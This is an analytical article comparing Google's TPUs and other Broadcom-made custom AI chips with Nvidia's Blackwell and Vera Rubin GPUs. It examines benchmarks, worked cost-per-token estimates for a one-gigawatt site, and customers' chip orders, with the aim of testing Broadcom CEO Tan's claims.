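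In Nvidia's rack, every GPU is one hop from every other through a switch. This doesn't guarantee the lowest latency, because hops don't all take equally long. Ibarra and colleagues say their forthcoming network tests show that even the older TPU torus often has lower latency than Nvidia's switch for small messages between experts.

### Inference results

Public inference tests have measured Ironwood, not the 8i. MLPerf, a set of standard tests that the industry body MLCommons runs in separate rounds for inference and training, provides little data on TPUs. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google entered its sixth-generation TPU in the April 2025 inference round but no TPU in the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. Even the April 2026 results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel are only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's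 *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026), because the companies used different systems, models and scenarios. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin first appeared in the September 2026 inference round.

Nvidia's April results show how much throughput can fall when users need quick answers. On DeepSeek R1, Nvidia lists 2.49 million tokens per second when no user is waiting and 0.25 million in the interactive test. Differences between the systems entered may account for some of that tenfold drop.

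SemiAnalysis published the first outside measurements of Ironwood five days after Broadcom's call. Ibarra and colleagues used InferenceX, the suite OpenAI used to test Jalapeño, to run Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. All the chips used 8-bit arithmetic and generated one token at a time.

With each user receiving 20 tokens per second, an Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, about 5% more than a B200 (8,903) or a B300 (8,925). Ironwood users waited longer for the first token, an average of 5.4 seconds compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At most other per-user speeds, Nvidia's GPUs had higher throughput per chip. Ironwood had a clearer advantage in tokens per dollar, because SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs less per hour.

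Output per watt is harder to judge because Ironwood's power rating is uncertain. At that one setting, ratings of 600 watts for Ironwood and 1,000 for the B200 would give Ironwood 75% more output per watt. If Ironwood's rating were also 1,000 watts, its lead would fall back to 5%.

Nvidia did better when operators could use a full GB300 rack and assign prefill and decode to separate groups of GPUs. With that setup, the rack was about 30% ahead in performance per dollar at mid-range response times. Google also separates prefill and decode in its own services but hadn't finished the software for outside customers to do so.

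By November, Google's partners had that software working for at least one model. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, tested Ironwood on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of long coding sessions:

| Model | Precision on Ironwood | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of the GB300 in 8-bit at every speed, and about level with it in 4-bit |
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8-bit, but behind Nvidia in 4-bit |
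| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and close to the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive with GPUs, for which its developers designed it |

These are good results for a chip without 4-bit arithmetic. They come from realistic workloads on several models, and Nvidia has had a chance to respond. Ironwood was still well ahead per dollar over most of the curve after Nvidia's first new 4-bit submission for the GB300 on Qwen3.5, although Shan and colleagues think further tuning could give Nvidia a slight lead.

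However, results per dollar can favour a slower chip if it is cheap enough, so they don't establish that an Ironwood outperforms a GPU. The comparisons are also with Blackwell rather than Vera Rubin. InferenceX now includes Vera Rubin as well as Ironwood and Jalapeño, but in early November it had no results for the 8i. Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to compete with a Vera Rubin rack because it adds 4-bit arithmetic. They know both systems well, so their forecast supports Tan's claim, but it isn't a measurement.

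### Training results

Tan's claim doesn't cover the initial training of large models, for which Google designed the 8t, a chip that MediaTek supplies. The 8i is used in later training, during reinforcement learning, when a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, and Gupta and Mugazambi list this kind of work among the 8i's main uses.

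The MLPerf training rounds of 2026 have tested Nvidia's systems much more thoroughly than TPUs. According to Wccftech, Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven tests in June, and no rival entered three of the language-model tests, including those with the two largest models. On three of the other tests, the nearest rival took between 4 and 21 times as long. Those gaps are a poor measure of the chips, because entrants can use as many as they like. Nvidia trained the smallest Llama model on 1,024 GPUs, according to its table of winning times (NVIDIA, 2026).

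Google (2026) reports ten results in the November round, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, which Google also rents to customers. None used either eighth-generation TPU. According to the headline of Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Google is keeping pace with Nvidia. That can't refer to outright speed, since Nvidia's platforms again had the fastest time on every test, and some of Google's results used Nvidia's GPUs.

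The same round included Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA compares with the GB300 using equal numbers of GPUs. On DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, 1,024 Rubins finished in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s in 8.03 minutes. Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 on the other six tests, including 1.4 times as fast in reinforcement learning, the part of training where the 8i would compete.

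Rubin was at most twice as fast as the GB300, although its rated 4-bit speed is 2.3 times as high and its bandwidth 2.75 times as high. Early software may explain some of the shortfall. Rubin's lead over the 8i in real work could likewise be smaller than the 3.5-fold gap in their ratings.

The DeepSeek-V3 test also helps show how much very large fast networks matter. The 1,024 Rubins filled more than 14 racks, so much of their communication had to leave NVLink. NVIDIA reports that the cluster kept over 97% of its efficiency when it grew from 256 GPUs to 1,024. At that scale, limiting each fast network to 72 GPUs evidently did little to slow training.

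Efficiency falls as clusters grow further. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave describes its scaling on the same model as near-linear. Its training time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s to 2.02 minutes on 8,192, which is 2.7 times as fast with four times as many GPUs, or about 69% efficiency. Google claims near-linear scaling for a network that links more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, but that is a design claim that would need a published training run to test.

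### Which frontier models trained on which chips

A benchmark that lasts a few minutes can't test whether a system stays reliable through months of training. The best evidence of that reliability is the models companies have trained on the system.

Vahdat (2026) says in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues. This conflicts a little with Tan's description of Ironwood as a chip for inference. Google Cloud also markets Ironwood for large-scale training in *Tensor Processing Units*.

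Among GPU users, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* names Midjourney, which trained version 8 of its image model on Blackwell, and Cohere, which trained three times as fast on GB200 racks. In GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*, Sam Altman of OpenAI calls Nvidia's infrastructure the foundation of OpenAI's frontier work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic praises Vera Rubin in the same article, so at least one frontier developer plans to use both kinds of chip. But both men were speaking for a supplier's product launch, and neither gave any measurements.

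TPUs can therefore train frontier models, which no other custom chip in this comparison has been shown to do. Outsiders can't tell how efficiently they do it, because Google could be using more chips or more time than a GPU user would need for the same result. The models were also trained on earlier TPUs, not the 8t.

One published project compares the results of training on TPUs and GPUs. Google engineers and the Allen Institute for AI used TPUs to reproduce Olmo 3 7B, an open model that the institute had trained on GPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TPU version matched the original on data held out from training, and that the TPUs achieved up to 57.4% of their peak arithmetic rate. Changing hardware therefore needn't change the model, but with only 7 billion weights, Olmo is too small to test the communication between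 chips that large models need.

### Nvidia's case for one platform

Nvidia's answer to specialised chips is a platform that handles many kinds of work. At its GTC conference, it presented Vera Rubin as a single platform for initial training, later training and inference, GamesBeat reports. After the November tests, Nvidia said its platform was the only one with results in all seven, from language models to image generation and recommendations, and argued that this matters to developers as much as the time on any single test. A buyer who doesn't know what models will look like in three years, or how much training those models will need, has good reason to value that range.

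TPUs have more trouble than GPUs with unfamiliar models. Llama 3 8B splits part of its calculation into pieces 128 wide, which leaves at least half of Ironwood's 256-wide grid idle during that step. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use pieces 64 wide, which leaves at least three-quarters idle. Ibarra and colleagues say a GPU loses almost no efficiency with these widths because it works on smaller tiles. They estimate that engineers can adapt a well-suited model to TPUs in weeks, but a badly suited one needs new low-level code before TPUs can match a GPU on it.

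That weakness is shrinking, at least for popular models. SemiAnalysis had TPU results for one open model in September and four in November, and outside software companies prepared some of them.

Nvidia has also started to specialise by adding the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 inference processors based on designs from the chip company Groq. The processors rely on SRAM instead of HBM, and the whole rack holds 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs about 500 gigabytes, so the rack works alongside Rubin GPUs, and the two kinds of chip jointly compute each layer for every new token. Before the racks were available, Nvidia claimed that the combination would deliver up to 35 times as much inference throughput per megawatt.

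Nvidia sells a general GPU with optional hardware for fast text generation, while Google makes two main chips that run the same JAX or PyTorch programs. The companies therefore differ less than the contrast between "one chip for everything" and "one chip per job" suggests. Both have concluded that very fast inference justifies dedicated hardware, which supports part of Tan's argument for specialised chips, but not his view that such a chip has to come from a customer designing for its own models.

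Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin also need checking against results. At GTC, Nvidia said the platform would train large mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. In November's DeepSeek-V3 test, Vera Rubin needed about half as many as the GB300, the later and faster version of Blackwell. For AI agents, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation in a new MLPerf test. In August, Nvidia had advertised a gain of up to thirtyfold, based on its own measurements. The two tests differ, but tenfold is the safer figure to compare with the 8i.

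### Where parity is plausible

The TPU 8i is very unlikely to match Rubin chip for chip. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the 8i would have to use its hardware 2.6 times as efficiently as Rubin to keep up. Ironwood has ratings close to the B200's and beat the B200 by only 5% at its best reported setting, so TPUs don't seem to have an advantage that large beyond what their ratings show.

Whether the 8i beats Rubin per watt depends on the 8i's power draw, which Google's specifications omit. The 8i could draw at most 700 to 900 watts to match Rubin's bandwidth per watt, depending on the version of Rubin, and at most about 520 to 660 watts to match its 4-bit arithmetic per watt. Gupta and Mugazambi put the 8i's performance per watt at up to twice Ironwood's. If that refers to peak arithmetic and Ironwood draws 600 watts, the 8i draws about 660 and roughly matches the less efficient version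 of Rubin on arithmetic. If Ironwood draws 1,000 watts, the 8i draws about 1,100 and is behind on both measures.

The 8i has its best chance of beating Vera Rubin when an operator spreads a large mixture-of-experts model over hundreds of chips and users need fast answers. Google designed Boardfly and the extra SRAM for this work, where it expects the 8i's biggest gain over Ironwood, up to 80% more performance per dollar. Nvidia added the Groq processors for the same work, so the 8i may have to beat a Rubin rack with Groq processors rather than a Rubin rack alone.

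In November Google announced the TPU 8i Max and lists it as "coming soon". It has twice the 8i's arithmetic rate, SRAM and memory bandwidth. That would give it about 17 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, still below a single Rubin but much closer than the 8i.

In the inference tests, a TPU matched or beat Nvidia's previous generation per dollar on several open models. Google's and Anthropic's use of TPUs for training shows that the chips work at the largest scale, but not how they compare with GPUs in speed or power. Tan's statement about the 8i and Vera Rubin goes beyond this evidence. It is plausible per watt or per dollar for some inference work, but probably wrong per chip, based on the published specifications.

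## Whether custom chips cost half as much

On the September call, Tan made claims about cost as well as speed. According to StatementDog, he said that Jalapeño could also run other frontier models, "all this at half the cost of a GPU". Later, when Rasgon asked about revenue per gigawatt, Tan said that an XPU costs "less than half". CRN reported the first statement as a claim about Jalapeño, but the second was about XPUs in general. Tan didn't say which GPU he meant, or whether he was comparing the price of a chip, the cost of equipping a gigawatt or the cost of producing a token.

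### Chip price and cost per gigawatt

On chip price alone, Tan is right by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood, while a GB300 costs $38,000 to $49,000 and its peak 8-bit rate is less than 10% higher than Ironwood's. But a buyer also needs servers, networking, a building and power, and a cheaper chip doesn't reduce those costs.

The gap narrows when the total includes infrastructure. Geopolitechs' *Are TPUs beating GPUs?* puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $39 billion with Grace Blackwell systems and $23 billion with a TPU-type system. (The article prints $39,000 and $23,000, which make sense only in millions.) The TPU site costs 59% as much, and infrastructure accounts for 69% of its total. Broadcom's financing partners raised $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs. If all of that pays for the one gigawatt, the saving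 is even smaller.

Cost per gigawatt is also a misleading measure. Suppose two chips have the same price and output, but one draws twice as much power. A gigawatt can run only half as many of the less efficient chips, so they cost half as much per gigawatt and produce half as much. A company that sells AI output needs to know the cost per token.

### Cost per token, worked for one gigawatt

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{\text{yearly capital cost} + \text{yearly running cost}}{\text{tokens per year}}$$

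Take a gigawatt of GPUs, with these assumptions:

- The equipment costs $40 billion, lasts five years and is then worth nothing.
- The site draws a full gigawatt all year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Each megawatt produces 2.8 million tokens per second, the figure NVIDIA gives for a GB300 system running DeepSeek R1.
- Interest, staff and the building cost nothing.

The equipment then costs $8 billion a year. Electricity costs $0.7 billion:

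$$1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$0.08 \approx \$0.7\ \text{billion}$$

The site produces about 88 quadrillion tokens a year, so a million tokens cost about $0.10.

NVIDIA's own estimate is $0.12 per million tokens. It assumes $2.65 per GPU-hour and 6,000 tokens per second from each GPU, which works out to $10.8 billion per gigawatt each year. In July, Ibarra and colleagues estimated $4.18 per million tokens for Vera Rubin when each user receives 350 tokens per second. At the throughput they give, that is $9.3 billion per gigawatt each year. The yearly cost in the example is therefore realistic, if a little low. The estimates per token differ so much because Ibarra and colleagues counted only output tokens, at a speed where each chip serves few users.

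Electricity makes up only 8% of the yearly cost. A chip that did the same work on half the power would save $0.35 billion, or 4%. If operators could buy as much power as they liked, performance per watt would matter little.

Grid connections, cooling and backup generation take much longer to add than GPUs, so operators can't quickly raise a site's power limit. Shan and colleagues give this as the reason xAI relies so heavily on on-site generation at its Colossus 2 data centre. On a site capped at one gigawatt, a more efficient chip produces more tokens to sell. Tan told analysts that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If so, 10% more tokens per watt would bring in another $3 billion a year, more than four times the site's annual electricity bill.

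Scarce power also makes a cheap chip less attractive. Suppose XPU equipment costs $20 billion instead of $40 billion, which lowers the yearly cost from $8.7 billion to $4.7 billion. The XPUs would still cost less per token even if they produced 40% fewer tokens. But at $30 billion of revenue per gigawatt, a 13% drop in output would lose $4 billion of sales and cancel the saving. An operator short of power could therefore sensibly choose the system with the higher cost per token.

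### Estimates for TPUs, Jalapeño and Nvidia's systems

SemiAnalysis has published estimates of total cost of ownership for both kinds of chip. They include the equipment, the data centre and electricity:

| System | Cost per chip-hour | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $1.03 | Google |
| Ironwood | about $1.21 | An AI lab that buys the chips |
| GB200 | $1.84 | An operator that owns the system |
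| GB300 | $2.36 | An operator that owns the system |
| Vera Rubin | $3.57 | An operator that owns the system |

The two Ironwood figures differ because a customer also pays the seller's margin, as SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* explains. SemiAnalysis gives Google's cost of $1.03 directly. The customer's cost of $1.21 follows from its benchmark results, in which Ironwood delivers 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the customer's cost and 76.7% more at Google's.

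An hour of Ironwood costs a customer about half as much as an hour of GB300 and a third as much as an hour of Vera Rubin. That is close to what Tan said, but the chips don't produce the same amount in an hour. Ironwood has a third of Rubin's memory bandwidth, so when bandwidth is the limit, it might be no cheaper per token than Rubin.

A comparison per gigawatt also depends heavily on how much power each chip draws. If an Ironwood draws 600 watts and the rest of the site draws as much again, a gigawatt powers about 830,000 of them. At the hourly figures above, they would cost $8.8 billion a year, nearly as much as Vera Rubin. If each draws 1,000 watts, a gigawatt powers 500,000, at $5.3 billion a year. That would be much closer to half the cost of Vera Rubin per gigawatt, even though the chip would be less efficient.

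The September tests of Ironwood on Qwen3.5 by Ibarra and colleagues also give the cost per token. The table shows Ironwood's cost as a share of Nvidia's, with all the chips using 8-bit arithmetic:

| Service level and cost basis | Against B200 | Against B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user, Google's cost | 57% | 43% |
| 20 tokens per second per user, customer's cost | 66% | 51% |
| 100 tokens per second per user, customer's cost | 82% | 66% |
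| Median response time of 20 seconds, customer's cost | 92% | 74% |

The claim that custom chips cost half as much holds against the B300 when users accept slow service. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, so Ironwood saved a fifth to a third. At a median response time of about 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues also say that Nvidia keeps its lead when its GPUs run models in 4-bit arithmetic.

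In SemiAnalysis's comparison, Jalapeño nearly matched Vera Rubin on output per dollar, so its tokens cost about as much as Rubin's, not half as much. A comparison with Blackwell better supports Tan's claim. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a token on a GB200 costs 1.5 times as much as on Vera Rubin at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200 to 250. If Jalapeño matches Rubin throughout that range, its tokens cost between a third and two-thirds as much as the GB200's. But most of OpenAI's Jalapeños will arrive in late 2027, when the alternative will be Rubin or a newer GPU.

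Speculative decoding, which only Rubin used in that comparison, could lower Jalapeño's cost. Shan and colleagues expect it to cut the cost by a factor of three to five, which would bring it well below half of Rubin's July cost. That forecast looks optimistic for bulk work, because the technique raised the GB300's peak output by much less. Rubin's cost should also fall as its software matures.

### Where a saving comes from

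Custom chips could be cheaper if their suppliers took a lower margin than Nvidia. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia's margin was about 70% and that margins on custom chips were 65%. "What are you really saving?" he asked. A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $33,300 at a 70% margin and $28,600 at 65%, a saving of 14%.

Huang's figures make the gap look small. Nvidia's margin was 75% in the summer quarter, and Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom makes 50–65% on TPUs. At those margins, if two chips cost the same to make, Broadcom's would sell for 29–50% less than Nvidia's. The difference in margin alone would halve the price only if Broadcom's margin were 50%, the bottom of Epoch's range. Shan and colleagues also attribute part, but not all, of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margin.

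A customer can get some of that saving without switching. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it had deployed a single TPU, because it had an alternative to bargain with. In the one-gigawatt example, a 30% discount would cut the GPUs' price from $40 billion to $28 billion. A $20 billion XPU system would then cost 71% as much as the GPUs.

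Leaving out functions has saved less silicon than one might expect. Jalapeño can't train new models, yet its peak 4-bit rate is about a quarter lower than that of a Rubin die of similar size. The benefit appears when the chip is running, and comes from its simpler memory system.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the largest gains to come from designing the model, software and chip together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he says that DeepSeek chose the dimensions of its V3 model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and those of V4 to suit Blackwell and Huawei's chip. He thinks DeepSeek's models run badly on TPUs, but that some other models run very well on TPUs and poorly on GPUs. He also thinks TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI, whose models use a smaller share of their weights for each token, and that GPUs could be equally bad for training Google's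 and Anthropic's models.

If he is right, no single cost ratio between XPUs and GPUs applies to every buyer. Benchmarks on open models may also understate what Google saves on Gemini, because many developers of open models tune them for GPUs.

### What offsets the saving

A customer that commissions a chip has to spread the design cost over the chips it buys. A $1 billion design programme would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip over a run of a million, but $10,000 over a run of 100,000, which is nearly the price of an Ironwood. OpenAI plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, or roughly a million chips at the power its racks draw, so its design cost should be bearable. Meta's chips will have shorter runs, because Broadcom expects to deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027 and to deploy 3 gigawatts across all three through 2028. Customers also pay for designs that fail,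 and Huang pointed to the number of custom chips that companies have cancelled.

Software can cost more through delay than through the engineering work itself. According to Ibarra and colleagues, getting Ironwood ready for its first model on Google's new software took hundreds of engineering hours, a trivial expense for a company with a gigawatt of chips. But $20 billion of equipment with a five-year life loses $0.33 billion of value every month, whether or not its software is ready.

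Poor tuning can have an even larger effect. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that software improvements alone raised the B300's throughput about 14-fold. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI lab's software. An XPU customer has to make such improvements itself, though Dylan Patel thinks AI models now write code well enough to have removed part of Nvidia's advantage.

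Huang's larger objection is that models change. He argued that tenfold gains come from new algorithms, such as new attention mechanisms or hybrids with state-space models, and that inventing them requires a programmable chip. Qwen3.5 is a partial counterexample. It combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent method that keeps a fixed amount of data for each user instead of a growing cache. After engineers wrote new routines for the model, Ironwood beat Blackwell on cost in most of the 8-bit comparisons.

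However, a close fit between model and chip can shorten the chip's useful life. Dylan Patel says that Google tunes each Gemini model for a particular TPU generation and that these models run poorly on older hardware.

An owner of surplus GPUs can rent them to thousands of companies. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* notes that the big cloud companies buy GPUs mainly because their customers want them. If computing capacity became abundant, Google's own services would keep its TPUs busy, but a smaller company with its own chip wouldn't have that internal demand. Broadcom is willing to guarantee part of the resale value of its XPUs in some financing deals, which suggests that investors aren't fully confident the chips will hold their value.

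The next table applies some of these costs to the one-gigawatt example. The building cost is an estimate of about $10 billion per gigawatt from *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). Lockwood scaled it up from the $3.3 billion Microsoft spent on a 450-megawatt Blackwell site, a sum too small to include the GPUs. The other changes are invented to show how much each could matter.

| Change to the example | GPUs, yearly cost ($ billion) | XPUs, yearly cost ($ billion) | XPUs' cost per token, as a share of GPUs' |
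|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 4.7 | 54% |
| Both need a $10 billion building that lasts 15 years | 9.4 | 5.4 | 57% |
| GPUs resell for 20% of their price, XPUs for nothing | 7.1 | 4.7 | 66% |
| XPUs produce 20% fewer tokens | 8.7 | 4.7 | 68% |
| XPUs last three years instead of five | 8.7 | 7.4 | 85% |
| All four changes | 7.8 | 8.0 | 129% |

Equipment at half the price doesn't quite halve the cost per token, because the electricity bill stays the same. The XPUs' useful life affects this comparison most. If they lasted only two and a half years, they would lose their entire cost advantage.

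### Nvidia's case for cost per token

Nvidia argues that buyers should judge systems by cost per token rather than chip price, and that its own systems cost the least by that measure. Its example compares two generations of its own GPUs. A GB300 costs about twice as much per hour as an H200 but produces around 65 times as many tokens, so the cost of a million tokens falls from $4.20 to $0.12. Cost per token is a sound measure, but this example provides no evidence about custom chips.

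Huang made a bolder argument in his March 2026 keynote, recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He said the wrong architecture isn't cheap enough "even if it's free", because an empty one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years, or $2.7 billion a year. With electricity, a site full of free chips would cost $3.4 billion a year, and a site full of GPUs $11.4 billion. The free chips would cost more per token only if they produced less than 30% as many tokens as the GPUs. With Lockwood's lower building cost, the threshold drops to 15%. Neither Ironwood nor Jalapeño is nearly that far behind the GPUs.

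Huang's argument that power limits what a site can earn is stronger. Lockwood correctly objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the operator's upfront spending, but a large enough gain in output can still outweigh a higher purchase price. However, this is a reason to choose whichever chip produces the most per watt, and in SemiAnalysis's comparison that was Jalapeño rather than Vera Rubin.

Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that, for customers, a rival chip doesn't have to be better than Nvidia's, only "not more than 70% worse", because Nvidia's margin is 70%. That figure is too generous to the rival because it assumes that the other supplier takes no margin and that power and buildings are free. If the rival chip costs as much to make as Nvidia's and its supplier takes the 65% margin that Huang mentioned, it can be only 14% worse before the customer loses money by switching. At a 50% margin,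 it can be 40% worse.

In the same interview, Huang said that no platform had a better ratio of performance to total cost than Nvidia's, and complained that the makers of TPUs and Trainium wouldn't submit results to SemiAnalysis's benchmark. The benchmark has since added Google's chip. In September, Huang's claim still held for Blackwell if its GPUs could use 4-bit arithmetic, but by November, whether it held depended on the model.

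## What customers have ordered and who pays for it

The largest buyers of accelerators know how fast their own models run on each chip and what each supplier would charge, which public benchmarks can't show. Their purchases are therefore good evidence about custom chips, though imperfect, because a buyer may also pick a chip that will arrive sooner or that somebody will lend the money for.

On the September call, Tan went through the plans of four of Broadcom's six XPU customers:

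| Customer | Chips | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPUs | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW more |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | First shipments | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
| Meta | Three generations of MTIA | First production shipments | Part of 3 GW | Rest of the 3 GW |
| Google | TPUs | Over 1 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |

Google's figure for 2026 comes from Broadcom's previous call, in June, which 研外之意 (2026), in *博通Q2*, summarises.

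Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts that Tan said customers wanted over fiscal 2027 and 2028. Meta accounts for another 3, which leaves only about 6 for Google and the two customers Tan didn't name. At Rasgon's $11–12 billion per gigawatt, those 6 would bring in roughly $70 billion over two years, which is consistent with "tens of billions" a year for Google.

Tan told analysts that Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027", according to StatementDog. This was a forecast, although a sub-heading in Strainer's article refers to Anthropic passing Google as Broadcom's largest customer. Anthropic and Google were each taking a little over a gigawatt in 2026, according to the June figures.

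When Anthropic passes Google as Broadcom's largest customer, it will still be buying chips that Google designed. Tan said Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027 will be TPU 8i. If its 2028 capacity also consists of TPUs, Anthropic's TPUs alone will make up half of the 30 gigawatts, and adding Google's own will raise the TPU share to perhaps two-thirds. Tan's case for co-developed chips therefore doesn't describe what Anthropic is doing.

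### Plans that aren't yet orders

Tan said repeatedly that Broadcom had "line of sight" to these deployments, which is weaker than having an order. By June, Meta had ordered 1 of its 3 gigawatts, for delivery from the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The MTIA chips due to ship in autumn 2026 presumably belong to an earlier order. The two unnamed customers had ordered $6 billion worth between them.

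Anthropic's planned capacity more than quadrupled in five months. In April, Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) put it at about 3.5 gigawatts, contingent on Anthropic's success. In June it was 5 gigawatts from 2027, and in September Tan added 10 more for 2028. Demand must be strong for the plan to grow that fast, but the plan could probably shrink quickly too, especially if the April condition also applies to the later amounts.

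Firm orders were also rising. In the quarter to 3 May, Broadcom received more than $30 billion of AI orders and shipped $10.8 billion. 研外之意 attributes the gap to customers ordering early because they need longer to arrange power and cooling than Broadcom needs to deliver chips. Still, $30 billion is less than a tenth of the $345 billion of AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for the next two fiscal years.

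### What the same customers buy elsewhere

None of the four customers depends on Broadcom's XPUs alone. OpenAI has been the most open about its mix. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, published the same day as OpenAI's benchmark results for Jalapeño, its finance chief calls the chip a "credible first-party path alongside the accelerators we use from other partners" (Friar, 2026). Those partners include Nvidia and AMD for GPUs, Cerebras, which makes a different kind of AI chip, and Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave for cloud capacity.

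Friar gives two reasons for buying from so many suppliers. Training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different things from a chip, and no supplier leads on all of them. Keeping a "credible choice" of suppliers also helps OpenAI hold prices down. That second reason would apply even if one chip were best at everything, so OpenAI's purchases of both Jalapeño and GPUs don't show that it considers either one inferior.

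Anthropic's main alternative to Broadcom's chips is another custom chip, Amazon's Trainium2. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone is roughly as large as everything Anthropic is getting from Broadcom in 2026. Anthropic is therefore the best example of a frontier developer that relies heavily on custom chips, although Amodei's endorsement of Vera Rubin suggests it also wants Nvidia's chips.

Google's purchases of Nvidia's GPUs depend partly on what its cloud customers prefer to rent. Meta's demand for GPUs is harder to judge. MTIA is for inference and recommendation, so Meta needs other hardware to train large models. Its 3 gigawatts of MTIA capacity could take over much of its everyday work without reducing that need.

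### Whether XPUs replace GPUs

So far, customers have mostly bought XPUs in addition to GPUs. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew by about 70% in the year to October 2026, and by more than a fifth in the last three months alone. That wouldn't have happened if they were replacing GPUs with XPUs on a large scale. But these figures cover hyperscalers as a group, so one of them could have cut its GPU orders while others raised theirs.

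An XPU can also replace a GPU that a customer would otherwise have bought later. Anthropic needs the computing power whoever makes the chips, so if Broadcom couldn't supply 5 gigawatts in 2027, Anthropic would presumably try to get much of it from Nvidia or Amazon. XPUs can therefore reduce Nvidia's future growth even while its sales rise.

How many GPU sales XPUs displace depends on whether chips or powered buildings run out first. When chips are scarce, customers buy every GPU and XPU they can get, so an order for one doesn't reduce sales of the other. When powered buildings are scarce, a gigawatt of XPUs occupies a site that could have held GPUs. Tan said both chip supply and data-centre sites limit Broadcom's forecast, so customers probably face both shortages to some degree. As chip production grows, XPUs and GPUs should compete more directly for sites.

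OpenAI could use Jalapeño to replace GPUs only in inference, while TPUs can also replace them in training. Anthropic's and Google's plans therefore threaten more of Nvidia's business per gigawatt than OpenAI's or Meta's do.

### Do a few developers generate most of the demand?

Custom chips have a large market if Tan is right that frontier developers generate the vast majority of AI compute demand, because these are the companies that can afford to commission them. If demand is instead spread across thousands of smaller users, most will buy or rent a standard product.

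Epoch AI's May analysis pointed the other way. Sales figures can't settle the matter because they show who bought a chip, not who uses it. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the autumn quarter, but that share may overstate how broad demand is, because some neoclouds rent their GPUs to frontier labs. CoreWeave is on Friar's list of OpenAI's suppliers. So are Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which means that part of what Nvidia sells to the big cloud companies also serves OpenAI.

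Frontier labs therefore account for more of the demand than lists of buyers show, though not necessarily the vast majority. Their share may well be growing toward that level, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans with Broadcom alone rise from about 1 gigawatt in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028.

Broadcom has six XPU customers, so demand would look concentrated to Tan even if it were spread more widely across the rest of the market. The company estimates that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its total revenue in the quarter to 3 May, up from 40% a year earlier, and it warns investors that losing any of them could seriously harm its business.

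### Google's other suppliers

Broadcom doesn't necessarily benefit when a customer chooses custom chips, and Google's plans are the clearest example. MediaTek supplies the TPU 8t, and Marvell has won part of the design work for a later TPU, according to 研外之意. The Marvell news had worried Broadcom's investors for months before the June call.

Tan accepted in June that Google would want more than one supplier, given how fast it uses up computing capacity. Broadcom's protection is an agreement, signed in April, to develop and supply future TPUs for Google through 2031. Tan said in September that the agreement would bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. Broadcom's lead over MediaTek in shipping the eighth-generation TPU counts in its favour, but it is weak evidence of how Google will divide the next generation between suppliers.

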